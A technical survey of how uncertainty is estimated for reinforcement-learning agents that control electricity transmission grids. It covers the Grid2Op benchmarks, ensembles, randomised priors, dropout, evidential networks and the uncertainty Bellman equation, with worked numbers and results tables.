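# Epistemic uncertainty and confidence guarantees for learned agents that control electricity grids

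## Learned controllers on electricity grids and the two kinds of uncertainty

An electricity transmission grid carries power at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the regions that consume it. People in control centres run it day and night. Since 2019 researchers have also trained neural networks to do part of this work by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The trained network, called the agent or policy, takes a state of the grid as input and outputs an action. It does this even for states unlike any in its training, and its output doesn't show which states these are. Research on epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, aims to identify them. Research on confidence guarantees has the stronger aim of putting a stated limit on how often the agent's decisions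 go wrong.

### What a grid operator controls

Operators have three standing duties, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*: keep every line within its thermal limit, keep voltages within a safe range, and keep generation equal to consumption. The thermal limit exists because current heats the conductor. A line that runs too hot sags towards the ground, and the heat can damage cables and transformers. The usual measure is the line's loading, its current divided by its limit:

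ρ = |I| / I_max

A loading of 1.05 means a line at 105% of its limit.

No operator can send power down a chosen line. Flows settle across the whole network according to physics, and when one line drops out its flow moves onto the others. To a first approximation the shift is linear. If line e carried f_e before it dropped out, the flow on another line ℓ becomes

f_ℓ′ = f_ℓ + L_ℓe · f_e

where the outage factor L_ℓe depends on the layout of the grid. With a factor of 0.3 and 200 MW on the lost line, line ℓ picks up another 60 MW. If that overloads it for long enough, automatic protection disconnects it too, more flow moves on, and the process can run through a region as a cascading failure. Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule: the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single credible component. A grid without one overloaded line can therefore still be insecure.

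The linear formula comes from the DC approximation, which ignores losses, voltage changes and reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid, and voltage largely depends on it. The full calculation, AC power flow, solves nonlinear equations for all nodes at once. It is slower and sometimes has no solution, which a simulator treats as a collapse. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) uses linear factors to pick out promising actions, then tests them with AC simulation.

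The cheapest actions change how the grid is connected. An operator can switch a line off or on, or split a substation. Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads attach to busbars, which are heavy conductors that normally act as one electrical node. Moving some of the attachments to a second busbar turns one node into two and reroutes the power at almost no cost. Redispatch (telling generators to produce more or less than planned) and curtailing wind or solar output both cost money. Operators can also charge or discharge batteries, and can adjust voltage by using transformer taps to change the ratio between a transformer's windings. However, in the competitions behind most of this research, the simulator controls voltage automatically, so success there is weak evidence of an agent's ability to control voltage.

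Splitting substations gives an agent a very large number of possible actions. Seven attachments can be assigned to two busbars in 2⁷ = 128 ways. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing, so only 64 of these are distinct, and one of those is the unsplit substation. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) counts the remaining 63 for a substation in the smallest benchmark grid, and more than 65,000 for a single substation in larger ones. Many teams therefore use a much shorter list of actions, which they select before or during training.

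### The task as a Markov decision process

Researchers model the task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The state s holds line loadings, generator outputs, loads and the current connections. The action a is one of the moves above. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent receives a reward r after each step. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as a weighted sum of three terms: one for surviving the step, one for spare capacity on the lines, and a penalty for the cost of redispatch and energy losses.

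What training tries to maximise is the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

with a discount factor γ just below 1. A value of 0.99 makes the agent look roughly 100 steps ahead, or eight hours at five minutes a step. Many agents contain a second network, the critic, which predicts this return for a state and an action:

Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]

Training pulls Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus γ times the critic's own prediction for the next state, so the critic learns from the states the agent has visited and from its own earlier predictions. For a pair (s, a) far from anything visited, Q(s, a) is an extrapolation, but nothing in the value itself shows this. Adding more critics does not by itself change that. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) describes an agent with one critic for reward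 and another for a safety cost, which weights the share of nodes outside their voltage range and the share of lines over their limit. In an unfamiliar state, the safety critic's prediction of danger is just as much an extrapolation.

### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

Nearly all the evidence below comes from Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. In each five-minute step, random faults occur, the agent's action takes effect, maintenance starts or ends, and an AC solver computes the new flows. The episode ends early if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes an island. Grid2Op leaves out fast transients and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment and inverters. RTE launched the "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) competitions in 2019 on a grid of 14 substations. Later editions used grids of up to 118 substations, with planned maintenance,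 batteries and an "opponent" that disconnects lines without warning. In 2021, RTE also asked agents to raise alarms. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the entries in second and third place in 2022 used no learned policy. AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* notice announced a successor to the series for 2026, together with contests on railways and air traffic.

### How well the agents do

RL2Grid offers the clearest comparison across grids because it runs the same standard algorithms on all of them. The figures here are for PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns a policy directly. Survival is the share of a one-month episode for which the grid stays up, averaged at the end of training, so 1 means a full month. In the plain version, the agent acts at every step. Under the idle rule, it does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. The restore rule also returns the grid to its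 original layout during calm periods.

| Grid | Plain PPO | With idle rule | With restore rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36-bus, maintenance and opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118-bus, maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118-bus, maintenance, opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

With a simple rule, the agent lasts almost a full month on the small grid. On the full 118-bus grid, the best of the three versions lasts about eight days on average and the plain one little more than a day. Results on the 118-bus grid are no better without an opponent, so the larger network alone seems to be too hard for these agents. All four rows are for the easiest level, at which the agent chooses among 50 preselected actions. The team also capped computing time at 48 hours, which may explain some of the shortfall.

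Recent methods nearly solve the 14-bus grid but not the 118-bus grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) combines a neural network with tree search through the simulator. On the 14-bus grid, its agent survived an average of 98.43% of a month's 8,064 steps, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) uses a network that represents the grid as a graph of busbars and lines, and its PPO agents got through 96.7% of held-out episodes on the same grid. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) tests one method on both grids in week-long runs of 2,017 steps. The method survived every step on 14 buses. On 118 buses with an opponent, it averaged 435 steps, or a day and a half, compared with 113 for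 plain PPO and 718 for a specialised agent derived from the 2023 winning entry.

Redispatch looks easier to learn than switching. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, Marchesini and colleagues trained a PPO agent to adjust generators and batteries on the 118-bus grid, and it survived 67% of the episode on average, compared with 29% when no action was taken. Their switching agents still failed on that grid. These episodes last a week, so the 67% is not directly comparable with the monthly figures in the table.

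Krame Kadurha and colleagues achieved the strongest 118-bus result among these studies with a controller that has no learned decision rule. It generates candidate actions by optimisation, simulates each ten minutes ahead and takes the best one. In the 2026 challenge it completed 189 of 208 test weeks, partly because of a loophole. The opponent calls off an attack on a region if one of the lines it could attack there is already out, so the controller keeps one such line per region disconnected. The loophole made only a modest difference in the team's own runs on 764 scenarios. The full controller completed 706, and a version that no longer opened those lines completed 679, even though it faced 2,378 attacks instead of 62. The team also tried learned components in earlier versions and found no detectable benefit. A conventional method that outperforms a learned agent is useful for safety, because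 an unreliable agent can hand over control to it.

### What is random and what is unknown

Suppose a line is at 105% of its limit, and we have to decide whether to trust the agent's proposal to split a substation to reroute part of the flow. Under the rules of the 2026 challenge, the line disconnects if the overload lasts more than three steps, or immediately if its loading exceeds 200%.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, writes the grid as

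s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)

where f is the physics and w_t stands for outside disturbances. The formula is a handy way to sort the doubts about the split. Some of them belong to w. The wind may pick up in the next quarter of an hour, load may rise, another line may fail. An agent with perfect knowledge of the grid would face the same gamble. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from randomness in the grid itself and that more data would not remove.

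Other doubts concern f, or what the agent has learned of it. This uncertainty is epistemic, and better data could reduce it. The split may produce a topology that the agent was not trained on. The easiest level of the large RL2Grid task offers only 50 of more than 73,000 switching actions, so most possible layouts never come up in training, though maintenance or a human operator may well create one. The grid model may also contain a wrong electrical parameter for one line, making the predicted relief too large.

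A controller's model of the grid can be wrong even in simulation. Krame Kadurha and colleagues report that on the challenge platform their code computed its linear flow factors from an object that the platform never updated, so after every switching action the controller kept using factors for the original layout. Comparing predicted and observed flows could have revealed this error, but more weather data would not have.

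A small calculation shows how the two parts add up. Let Y be 1 if the overloaded line is still in service an hour after the split and 0 if not, and let θ stand for the facts about the grid that data could settle. Then

Var(Y) = E_θ[Var(Y | θ)] + Var_θ(E[Y | θ])

The first term on the right is aleatoric and the second epistemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the split works 95% of the time if the line parameter in the model is right and 45% of the time if it is wrong, and that either is equally likely. The overall chance of success is 70% and the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.1475 is aleatoric and 0.0625 epistemic. Measuring the line removes the epistemic term and shows whether the true chance is 95% or 45%. If the 70% came from gusty wind alone, measuring the line would not help, and the sensible response would be a larger safety margin. An operator who sees only the 70% cannot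 tell whether to measure the line or increase the margin. Estimates of the epistemic part often rely on the disagreement within an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately on the same task.

The border between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the agent can observe. In the 2026 challenge, the simulator draws each region's schedule of attacks at the start of the episode and hides it. The timing is fixed from then on, but no observation reveals it, so for the agent it counts as aleatoric. Uncertainty about the pattern of targets is epistemic, because an agent can learn from experience that the most heavily loaded of the lines open to attack is four times as likely to be the target as the least loaded, even though it can never foresee the next attack.

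### A score, a probability and a guarantee

Papers in this literature use "confidence" for several different numbers. The weakest is a score, which only ranks situations or actions. Scores are commonly tested by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. An area of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which candidate actions would survive later outages, the area reached only 0.57 to 0.61. An agent that used a threshold on such a weak score to decide when to hand over control would do so almost at random.

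Scores for actions can look like probabilities without being probabilities. Dogoulis and Cordy train a network to predict the highest line loading R(a) after each action a, then give the action a weight proportional to exp(−R(a)/τ), where the designer chooses τ. The weights add up to 1. Two actions with predicted loadings of 0.95 and 1.05 get weights of 73% and 27% when τ = 0.1, but 88% and 12% when τ = 0.05. The grid and the ranking of the actions are the same in both cases, so neither 73% nor 88% can be read as the chance that the first action works. This is not a flaw in the method, which uses the weights only to guide the choice of action.

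Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the cases given a 90% chance of success turn out well. Calibrated probabilities can still be useless for a single decision. A forecaster that gave every week of the 2026 test a 91% chance of completion would have been calibrated, since 189 of the 208 weeks (91%) were completed, but it would not have identified any of the 19 weeks that failed. Deciding when to hand over control therefore requires probabilities that are calibrated and also rank cases well by risk.

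A guarantee is a bound together with the assumptions under which it holds. A statistical guarantee specifies a tolerated violation rate α and a confidence level 1−δ. With δ = 0.05, a standard binomial calculation on the 2026 controller's 19 failures in 208 test weeks bounds its failure rate at about 13% a week. Dogoulis and Cordy's agent had no failures on the 14-bus grid, but it was tested for only five weeks, so the same calculation bounds its failure rate at 45%. Both figures assume that test weeks and future weeks are independent draws from the same conditions. For the 2026 controller, those conditions include an opponent that sometimes calls off attacks. If it faced an opponent that never did, the test results would no longer support the 13% bound, even if the controller's code were unchanged.

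Other guarantees depend on a model of the grid. In Malik's method, a program simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. Malik describes safety under this check as independent of how good the policy is or what it was trained on. That is correct about the policy, but the check evaluates f(s_t, a_t) without the disturbance w_t, so it assumes that the simulator is right and that nothing unexpected happens during the step. If the simulator has the wrong parameter for the line at 105%, the split can pass the check and leave the line overloaded.

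## Estimating what a value network has not learned

A critic's prediction does not show how much data supports it, so researchers add a second number that estimates how far the prediction might move if the critic had more data. Some methods compute this number from the disagreement between networks, others from random parts inside one network or from the distance to the training data. In every case the number is a score that does not determine how often predictions with that score turn out badly wrong, even when it is a variance in the units of the return.

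Most of these methods come from research on exploration, in which an agent receives a bonus during training for visiting states where its critic is uncertain. If a method fails to flag an unfamiliar state during exploration, training takes somewhat longer, whereas the same failure in a monitor leaves an unreliable agent in control of the grid. Good results in exploration are therefore only indirect evidence that a method is suitable for monitoring.

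### Ensembles and bootstrapped values

The K networks of a deep ensemble start from different random weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed it in 2017 for ordinary prediction. For critics, the score is the spread of the K predictions around their mean Q̄:

σ²(s, a) = Σ_k (Q_k(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))² / (K − 1)

Five critics that predict 58, 60, 61, 62 and 64 have a mean of 61 and a σ of 2.2. Five that predict 20, 45, 61, 80 and 99 have the same mean but a σ of 31. Training brings the critics' predictions closer together where data are plentiful, but elsewhere the predictions still differ because the critics started with different initial weights.

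An ensemble of K networks requires K training runs, K sets of weights in memory and K forward passes per decision. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used five to ten networks and found no appreciable gain beyond ten. However, even in theory, a variance computed from a few networks is a noisy estimate. In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) proved that for infinitely wide networks this variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Its relative standard error is then √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% for five networks, 47% for ten and 24% for 35. With five networks, whether a state's variance exceeds a fixed threshold therefore depends largely on the random starting weights.

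The spread also combines the effects of randomness in training and of which data the networks happened to receive. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separated these effects in supervised tests that included image classification, and found that training randomness contributes more. Training randomness alone gave around 90% of the ensemble's estimate, with a correlation of about 0.95. The paper takes this as support for ensembles and suggests that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. I would not follow that advice for a grid monitor, because a larger ensemble steadies the average prediction but adds no information about a state that never came up in training.

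Bootstrapping also varies the data, by training each member on its own random resample of the agent's experience. Osband and colleagues brought it into deep reinforcement learning in 2016. In a common version, each transition gets a separate random weight for each member, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The weight is zero with probability e⁻¹, or 37%, and the transition then has no effect on that member's training. If a fault occurred once in training, more than a third of the members were therefore not trained on it, and their predictions for it can differ from the rest. If it occurred ten times, only about one member in 22,000 was not trained on it. If it never occurred, resampling adds nothing. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by adding artificial data in regions the agent has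 not visited.

Researchers disagree on whether resampling the data for each network in an ensemble is worthwhile. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) trained an ensemble of ten networks on Atari games, hiding part of the data from each, and calls the resulting independence "integral to the validity" of its estimates. *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* (Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which different starting weights were enough.

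### Randomised priors and epistemic neural networks

In unvisited regions, the spread of a plain ensemble depends on how much of the starting weights survives training, which nobody controls directly. In 2018 Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer made this part explicit by adding a fixed random network to each member. Eilers, Burton and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, write it as

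Q_k(s, a) = f(s, a; θ_k) + β p_k(s, a)

Training changes f but not the fixed network p_k, whose output is scaled by β. Suppose the correct value is 60, β is 1, and the fixed networks of two members output 5 and −8. The trained parts learn to output 55 and 68, so both sums are 60. In an unfamiliar state, the fixed networks might output −10 and 9. If the trained parts still output roughly 55 and 68, the two critics predict about 45 and 77. At run time, the method requires one more forward pass per member.

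Random prior functions fail when they are too simple. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) plotted the usual priors, which are small networks with random weights, and found that they were almost straight lines over the region of interest. If the trained part of the model cancels a straight line at a few points, it also cancels it between them. In a one-dimensional test with three clusters of training points, both a bootstrapped ensemble and an ensemble with such priors became confident in the gaps between clusters, even though their predictions there were inaccurate.

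An epistemic neural network, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2023, generalises the idea. It takes an extra input z, drawn at random, and outputs

e(x, z) = f_θ(x, z) + g(x, z)

where x is the ordinary input (here a state and an action) and g is the fixed prior. Training minimises the squared error averaged over z, and the variance over z is the score. If each value of z selects a separate network, this is just an ensemble with priors. If the values of z share most of the network, memory and computation fall, but so does the independence of the predictions. The run-time cost is one pass for each z sampled, apart from any layers they share.

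Diaz-Bone and colleagues replace the almost linear prior with a sum of random cosine waves, whose length scale ℓ the designer sets. The correlation between the prior's values at two inputs a distance d apart is approximately exp(−d²/2ℓ²). It is 0.61 at one length scale and 0.01 at three, so the trained part has little basis for cancelling the prior far from the data. The estimate therefore remains uncertain in the gaps between clusters of data, provided that the distance between inputs reflects how different their consequences are. This is doubtful for switching actions, because an untried action in a familiar state differs from a familiar state-action pair only in the few inputs that encode the action, but may reroute power through much of the grid.

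### Dropout and evidential networks

Monte Carlo dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty from a single trained network. Dropout, a common way to regularise training, switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to keep it on after training. *When to ASK* (2026) describes passing the same input through the network T times, with different units off each time, and using the variance of the outputs as the estimate. The method needs no extra parameters or training runs, only T forward passes per decision.

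The weakness shows in a network with one input x and one weight w. Let dropout keep the input with probability p and divide it by p to preserve the average. The variance is then

σ² = (wx)² (1 − p) / p

For a prediction of 60 and p = 0.9, σ is 20. The formula does not include the number of training cases, so once the weight has settled, σ stays at 20 even after another million cases. In a large network, training does affect the spread, but the designer's choice of dropout rate still strongly affects it too. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* says that ensembles generalise better than dropout but rarely match Gaussian processes, an exact statistical method that becomes computationally demanding on large data sets.

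Evidential networks are cheaper still at run time, since one pass through one network is enough. The network outputs the parameters of a whole distribution over possible answers. In the usual version for regression these are a mean m, a count κ of imaginary observations behind that mean, and two noise parameters b and c. They give

aleatoric variance = b / (c − 1)
epistemic variance = b / (κ(c − 1))

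However, observed outcomes determine only a combination of κ and b. With c = 2, choosing κ = 1 and b = 1 gives an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 1, while κ = 4 and b = 1.6 gives 1.6 and 0.4. Both choices predict the same distribution of outcomes, so no amount of outcome data can distinguish them. The split depends on an additional penalty that the designer chooses for the training loss. In an unfamiliar state, κ is also an extrapolation, like any other output. *Probabilistic Methods for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of a 2026 doctoral thesis by Akgül, lists evidential learning among its tools, but the comparisons at the end of this section include neither evidential networks nor dropout.

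### Distance in the learned features

The last hidden layer of a critic turns each state into a vector of features φ(s), from which the output layer computes the value of every action. A new state can be compared with the training data in this space. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, stack the features of all states in which the agent took action a into a matrix Φ_a and use the score

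ν(s, a) = c² φ(s)ᵀ (Φ_aᵀ Φ_a)⁻¹ φ(s)

with a constant c. If the agent took the action in 100 states with features (1, 0) and in one state with features (0, 1), the score (for c = 1) is 0.01 for another state of the common kind and 1 for another of the rare kind. When every state has a feature of its own, the score is simply one divided by the number of visits. The calculation is a small matrix product per action, and each new observation updates the inverse matrix directly. Other methods fit a probability density to the features and treat low density as high uncertainty.

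All of these methods treat the features as correct. States that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task get roughly the same features. O'Donoghue and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an exploring agent then ignores changes such as a new background in a game. For a monitor it can be a serious fault. If a transformer never influenced the reward in training, the features need not reflect its condition. If that condition later matters, the new state can still have almost the same features as thousands of familiar ones, and so get a low uncertainty score.

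### Why value learning is harder than prediction

In ordinary prediction, every training case comes with a measured answer. In the critic's target,

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

only the reward r is observed. Doubt about the present value therefore has to include doubt about the value of the next state, as van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, explain.

How well an ensemble's disagreement reflects doubt about later steps depends on how the critics' training targets are computed. Suppose two critics value the next state at 40 and 80, with reward r = 1 and discount factor γ = 0.99. In the bootstrapped ensembles of Osband and colleagues, each critic has its own target, so the two learn 40.6 and 80.2 for the present state and their disagreement about the next state carries over. Kanazawa and colleagues average the critics' predictions to form a shared target,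 so both critics learn 60.4. With enough training, they agree on every frequently visited state-action pair, including pairs that lead directly to unfamiliar states. Their disagreement then measures the novelty of the present step and leaves out most of the doubt about later ones.

The theory behind such estimates is also less settled than in ordinary prediction. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, pointed out that earlier Bayesian methods wrongly treated the targets y as samples of the true value. Van der Vaart and colleagues have since shown that a broad class of these methods converges to a single final distribution over values, whatever the starting point, when learners repeatedly update the distribution and then copy it into the targets. The proof assumes that the noise is independent of the targets, and it does not show that the final distribution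 accurately describes the agent's ignorance.

Estimation is also harder because the agent's own behaviour produces the data. If the critic undervalues an action early on, the agent rarely tries it again, so the error can persist. Rules around the agent also limit the data. Under the idle rule described earlier, for example, training contains almost no switching in calm conditions. As the policy improves, it also moves away from the states in its older data.

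Errors then spread backwards through the targets. If the critic overestimates a state by 10, it passes on 9.9 to the state before, and about 8.2 to a state twenty steps earlier. Randomised priors add to the problem. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that, with a prior g in both the prediction and the target, the trained part in effect learns from an altered reward:

r̃ = r + γ g(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z)

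The last two terms are random and unrelated to the task. In the team's experiments, this noise made value estimates less stable and left the uncertainty nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar states. The remedy uses three networks. One learns the value from the reward alone, another learns to cancel the prior on visited states, and a third adds up what remains after this cancellation along the path ahead.

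### The uncertainty Bellman equation

That last step, adding up local doubts along the path, has an equation of its own. O'Donoghue and colleagues proposed it in 2017. To derive it, treat the average reward r̂ and the transition probabilities P̂ as unknown quantities with a probability distribution that reflects the data so far. Each possible version of the grid gives a different value:

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s, a) π(a′|s′) Q̂(s′, a′)

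The sum runs over all next states and actions. We want the variance of Q̂(s, a).

Assume that no state recurs within an episode, which a time stamp in the state ensures, and that what we don't know about one state is independent of what we don't know about another. The unknowns at the present step are then independent of the values further on. The law of total variance, used earlier for the line parameter, splits the variance into two terms. One is the variance that remains when we replace all later values by their averages. It depends only on the present step, and we call it the local uncertainty ν(s, a). The other comes from the later values. Multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ², and the variance of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the variances. Together,

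Var Q̂(s, a) ≤ ν(s, a) + γ² E[Var Q̂(s′, a′)]

Putting an equals sign in place of the inequality defines the uncertainty u:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² E[u(s′, a′)]

Working backwards from the end of the episode shows that u is never smaller than the true variance. The equation for u has the same form as the one for the return, with ν as the reward and γ² as the discount, so a network can learn u the same way a critic learns Q.

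If the local uncertainty is 1 everywhere, then u = 1 + γ²u, and so

u = 1 / (1 − γ²)

This is about 10.3 for γ = 0.95 and about 50.3 for γ = 0.99. Van der Vaart and colleagues' formula for the spread of their final distribution reduces to the same expression when there is only one state and one action. In standard deviations, a local uncertainty of 1 grows to 3.2 and 7.1, whereas summing discounted standard deviations instead of variances would give 20 and 100. O'Donoghue and colleagues criticise older exploration bonuses for this mistake, which makes long sequences of steps look far more uncertain than they are.

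The equation also determines how far in advance u can warn of an unfamiliar state. If the agent is certain to reach a state with local uncertainty 1 in k steps, that state adds γ^(2k) to the current u. With γ = 0.99, half of the uncertainty is left after 34 steps, which is nearly three hours at five minutes a step. With γ = 0.95, less than half is left after seven steps. If the agent has only a 10% chance of reaching the state, the contribution falls to a tenth, so averaging can hide a rare but disastrous path.

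*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) measures how loose the bound is. In a small example with two unknown probabilities, the true variance at the starting state was 15.7, while the tightest earlier version of the equation gave 21.3. The excess comes from the averaging step in the derivation and disappears when both the environment and the policy are deterministic. Subtracting it from the local uncertainty gives the exact variance. For a monitor, a bound that is too high is safer than one that is too low, because it causes unnecessary handovers but not missed ones.

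The guarantee no longer holds with neural networks. O'Donoghue and colleagues place their deep version "firmly in the territory of heuristic" because states recur, the policy keeps changing, and the local uncertainty comes from the feature score above. The network that predicts u also extrapolates in unfamiliar states, where its estimate can fall below the bound. The heuristic still worked well for exploration, improving a standard agent's performance over random exploration in 51 of 57 Atari games while slowing the agent by about 10%.

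### Agreement without knowledge

A small σ means that the networks agree, but they can agree without having learned the right answer. Members of an ensemble normally share their architecture and most of their data. If the architecture tends to continue trends in straight lines, all members do so, as in the gaps between the training clusters of Diaz-Bone and colleagues. Training the members on shared targets removes more of their disagreement.

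An error in the simulator is worse, because it leaves no trace in the spread at all. Let Q_sim be the correct value in the simulator and Q_real the correct value on the actual grid. The error of critic k is

Q_k − Q_real = (Q_k − Q_sim) + (Q_sim − Q_real)

The second bracket is the same for every critic, so it cancels when we compare each one with the average. Suppose the simulator sets a line's thermal limit too high, and the five critics from the first example predict a mean return of 61 with σ = 2.2. On the real grid the line trips and the return is 20, so the error is 41, almost nineteen times σ. More training would bring the critics closer to Q_sim, so σ would shrink while their estimates stayed wrong.

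Comparing states with the training data doesn't solve this either. Eilers and colleagues define distribution shift as a change in the dynamics, where the same state and action lead to different next states than in training, so the state at the moment of decision can be familiar. Training the ensemble members in simulators with different parameters is a partial remedy. Uncertainty about a parameter, such as a line's limit, then shows up as disagreement among the members, but only if the designers thought to vary that parameter.

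Networks can also disagree because several actions are equally good. Eilers and colleagues consider ensembles of agents that each propose an action, and use the variance of the vote counts as a measure of confidence. With ten agents and four actions, a unanimous vote has a variance of 18.75 and an even split between two actions has 6.25. The split is harmless if both actions are equally good, as when two agents propose the same substation configuration with the two busbars swapped. Eilers and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the disagreement found in the most similar familiar situation, which requires a reliable way to find that situation. Measuring disagreement over predicted returns avoids part of the problem, since critics can predict the same return, such as 60, for both actions.

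### Recent comparisons

The broadest recent treatment is a Delft University of Technology thesis, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026). It starts from the problem that methods with good theory need a lot of computation, while researchers understand the less demanding methods less well. In one result, small ensembles whose members represent the distribution of returns in different ways explored difficult environments better than larger ensembles of identical designs, so the variety of members can matter more than their number.

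Random network distillation, published by Burda and colleagues in 2019, trains a network to imitate a fixed random network on the states the agent has visited, and uses the remaining error as an uncertainty score. It needs two networks instead of K. Zanger proves that for infinitely wide networks this error matches the variance of a deep ensemble. However, the equivalence holds for local uncertainty, and the score does not include uncertainty about later steps.

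Zanger and colleagues built a single-model method that does include them, called universal value-function uncertainties (UVU). It also starts from a fixed random network g, but gives the learning network an artificial reward:

r_g = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

By construction, g is the value function for this reward. The learner can recover g if the data cover everything the policy will do, but if the policy ever takes an action that is missing from the data, the learner cannot, and the error also appears at earlier steps. The artificial reward is the same difference that leaks into the targets of randomised priors, with the sign reversed. That difference was noise in the task when using randomised priors, but it is the only thing the network learns here.

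The test used a small grid world with four coloured doors, where the agent had to open the door of a given colour. All agents learned from a fixed set of recordings of an expert that always failed in certain cases, such as doors on the north wall. At the start of each trial, the agent could reject a fixed number of colours and then had to attempt one of the rest. A good uncertainty score leads the agent to reject the tasks that the recordings do not help with. The table gives the average return for three maximum sizes of the world.

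| Basis for rejecting tasks | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Distillation with an added prior mechanism | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |
| 3 critics with randomised priors | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| 15 critics with randomised priors | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| 35 critics with randomised priors | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
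| UVU, one model | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

Plain distillation did worse than rejecting tasks at random. Almost every combination of task and layout appeared somewhere in the recordings, so the novelty of the first state had little to do with whether the agent would succeed. I think this is the most important result here for grid monitoring, because an agent can have an unusual plan for the next few hours even when the grid state is ordinary. The table also shows an exception to the advice to stop at ten networks, since going from 15 critics to 35 still added 0.44 at the largest size. UVU matched the large ensemble with much less computation, and their 90% intervals overlap at size 10.

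Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead tested whether the scores detect unfamiliar inputs and whether they correlate with the size of the error. They took eight standard regression data sets, removed the middle third of the data along one input dimension, and trained on most of the rest. In the next table, the detection column gives the area under the ROC curve for separating familiar inputs from removed inputs with unusually large errors. The other columns give the correlation between the score and the size of the error, on the eight data sets and on artificial data with a known true function.

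| Method | Detection | Correlation with error | Same, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| Ensemble with ordinary random priors | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

On the real data sets, the best detector was not the best predictor of errors. On the Power data set, the cosine priors with ℓ = 0.25 reached a detection score of 0.907, but their correlation with error was only 0.015, probably because the priors never used the measured answers in this test. Their score depends only on where an input lies, while the members of a bootstrapped ensemble fit the answers and disagree more where these are hard to fit. The ensemble's correlation was higher but still weak, at 0.304. The true error on the real data sets was also unknown, so the team estimated it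 with a network trained on all the data.

To test value learning directly, the same team then froze a half-trained policy for swinging up a pole on a cart, trained only the critics for two million steps, and compared their predictions with returns from simulated runs. Ordinary training gave almost the same uncertainty everywhere. With the divided networks described above, uncertainty fell in frequently visited states and stayed high in rarely visited ones. Both versions predicted the value poorly in some rarely visited states, and the true return was sometimes more than one standard deviation from the prediction. On a simulated running robot, the divided version was better on both measures only for length scales of 2.5 and above.

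In exploration tests without any reward, the results depended heavily on the task. An ensemble with randomised priors explored a spiral maze well but helped little on the running robot or in a grid-shaped puzzle. Random network distillation showed the opposite pattern. The new method matched or beat both in every environment, but the team chose its length scale separately for each one after trial runs. The best value was 1 in the maze, where a state has two coordinates, and 7.5 for the robot, where it has 17. Observations of a large electricity grid have far more coordinates, and such trials can't cover conditions that the simulator doesn't contain.

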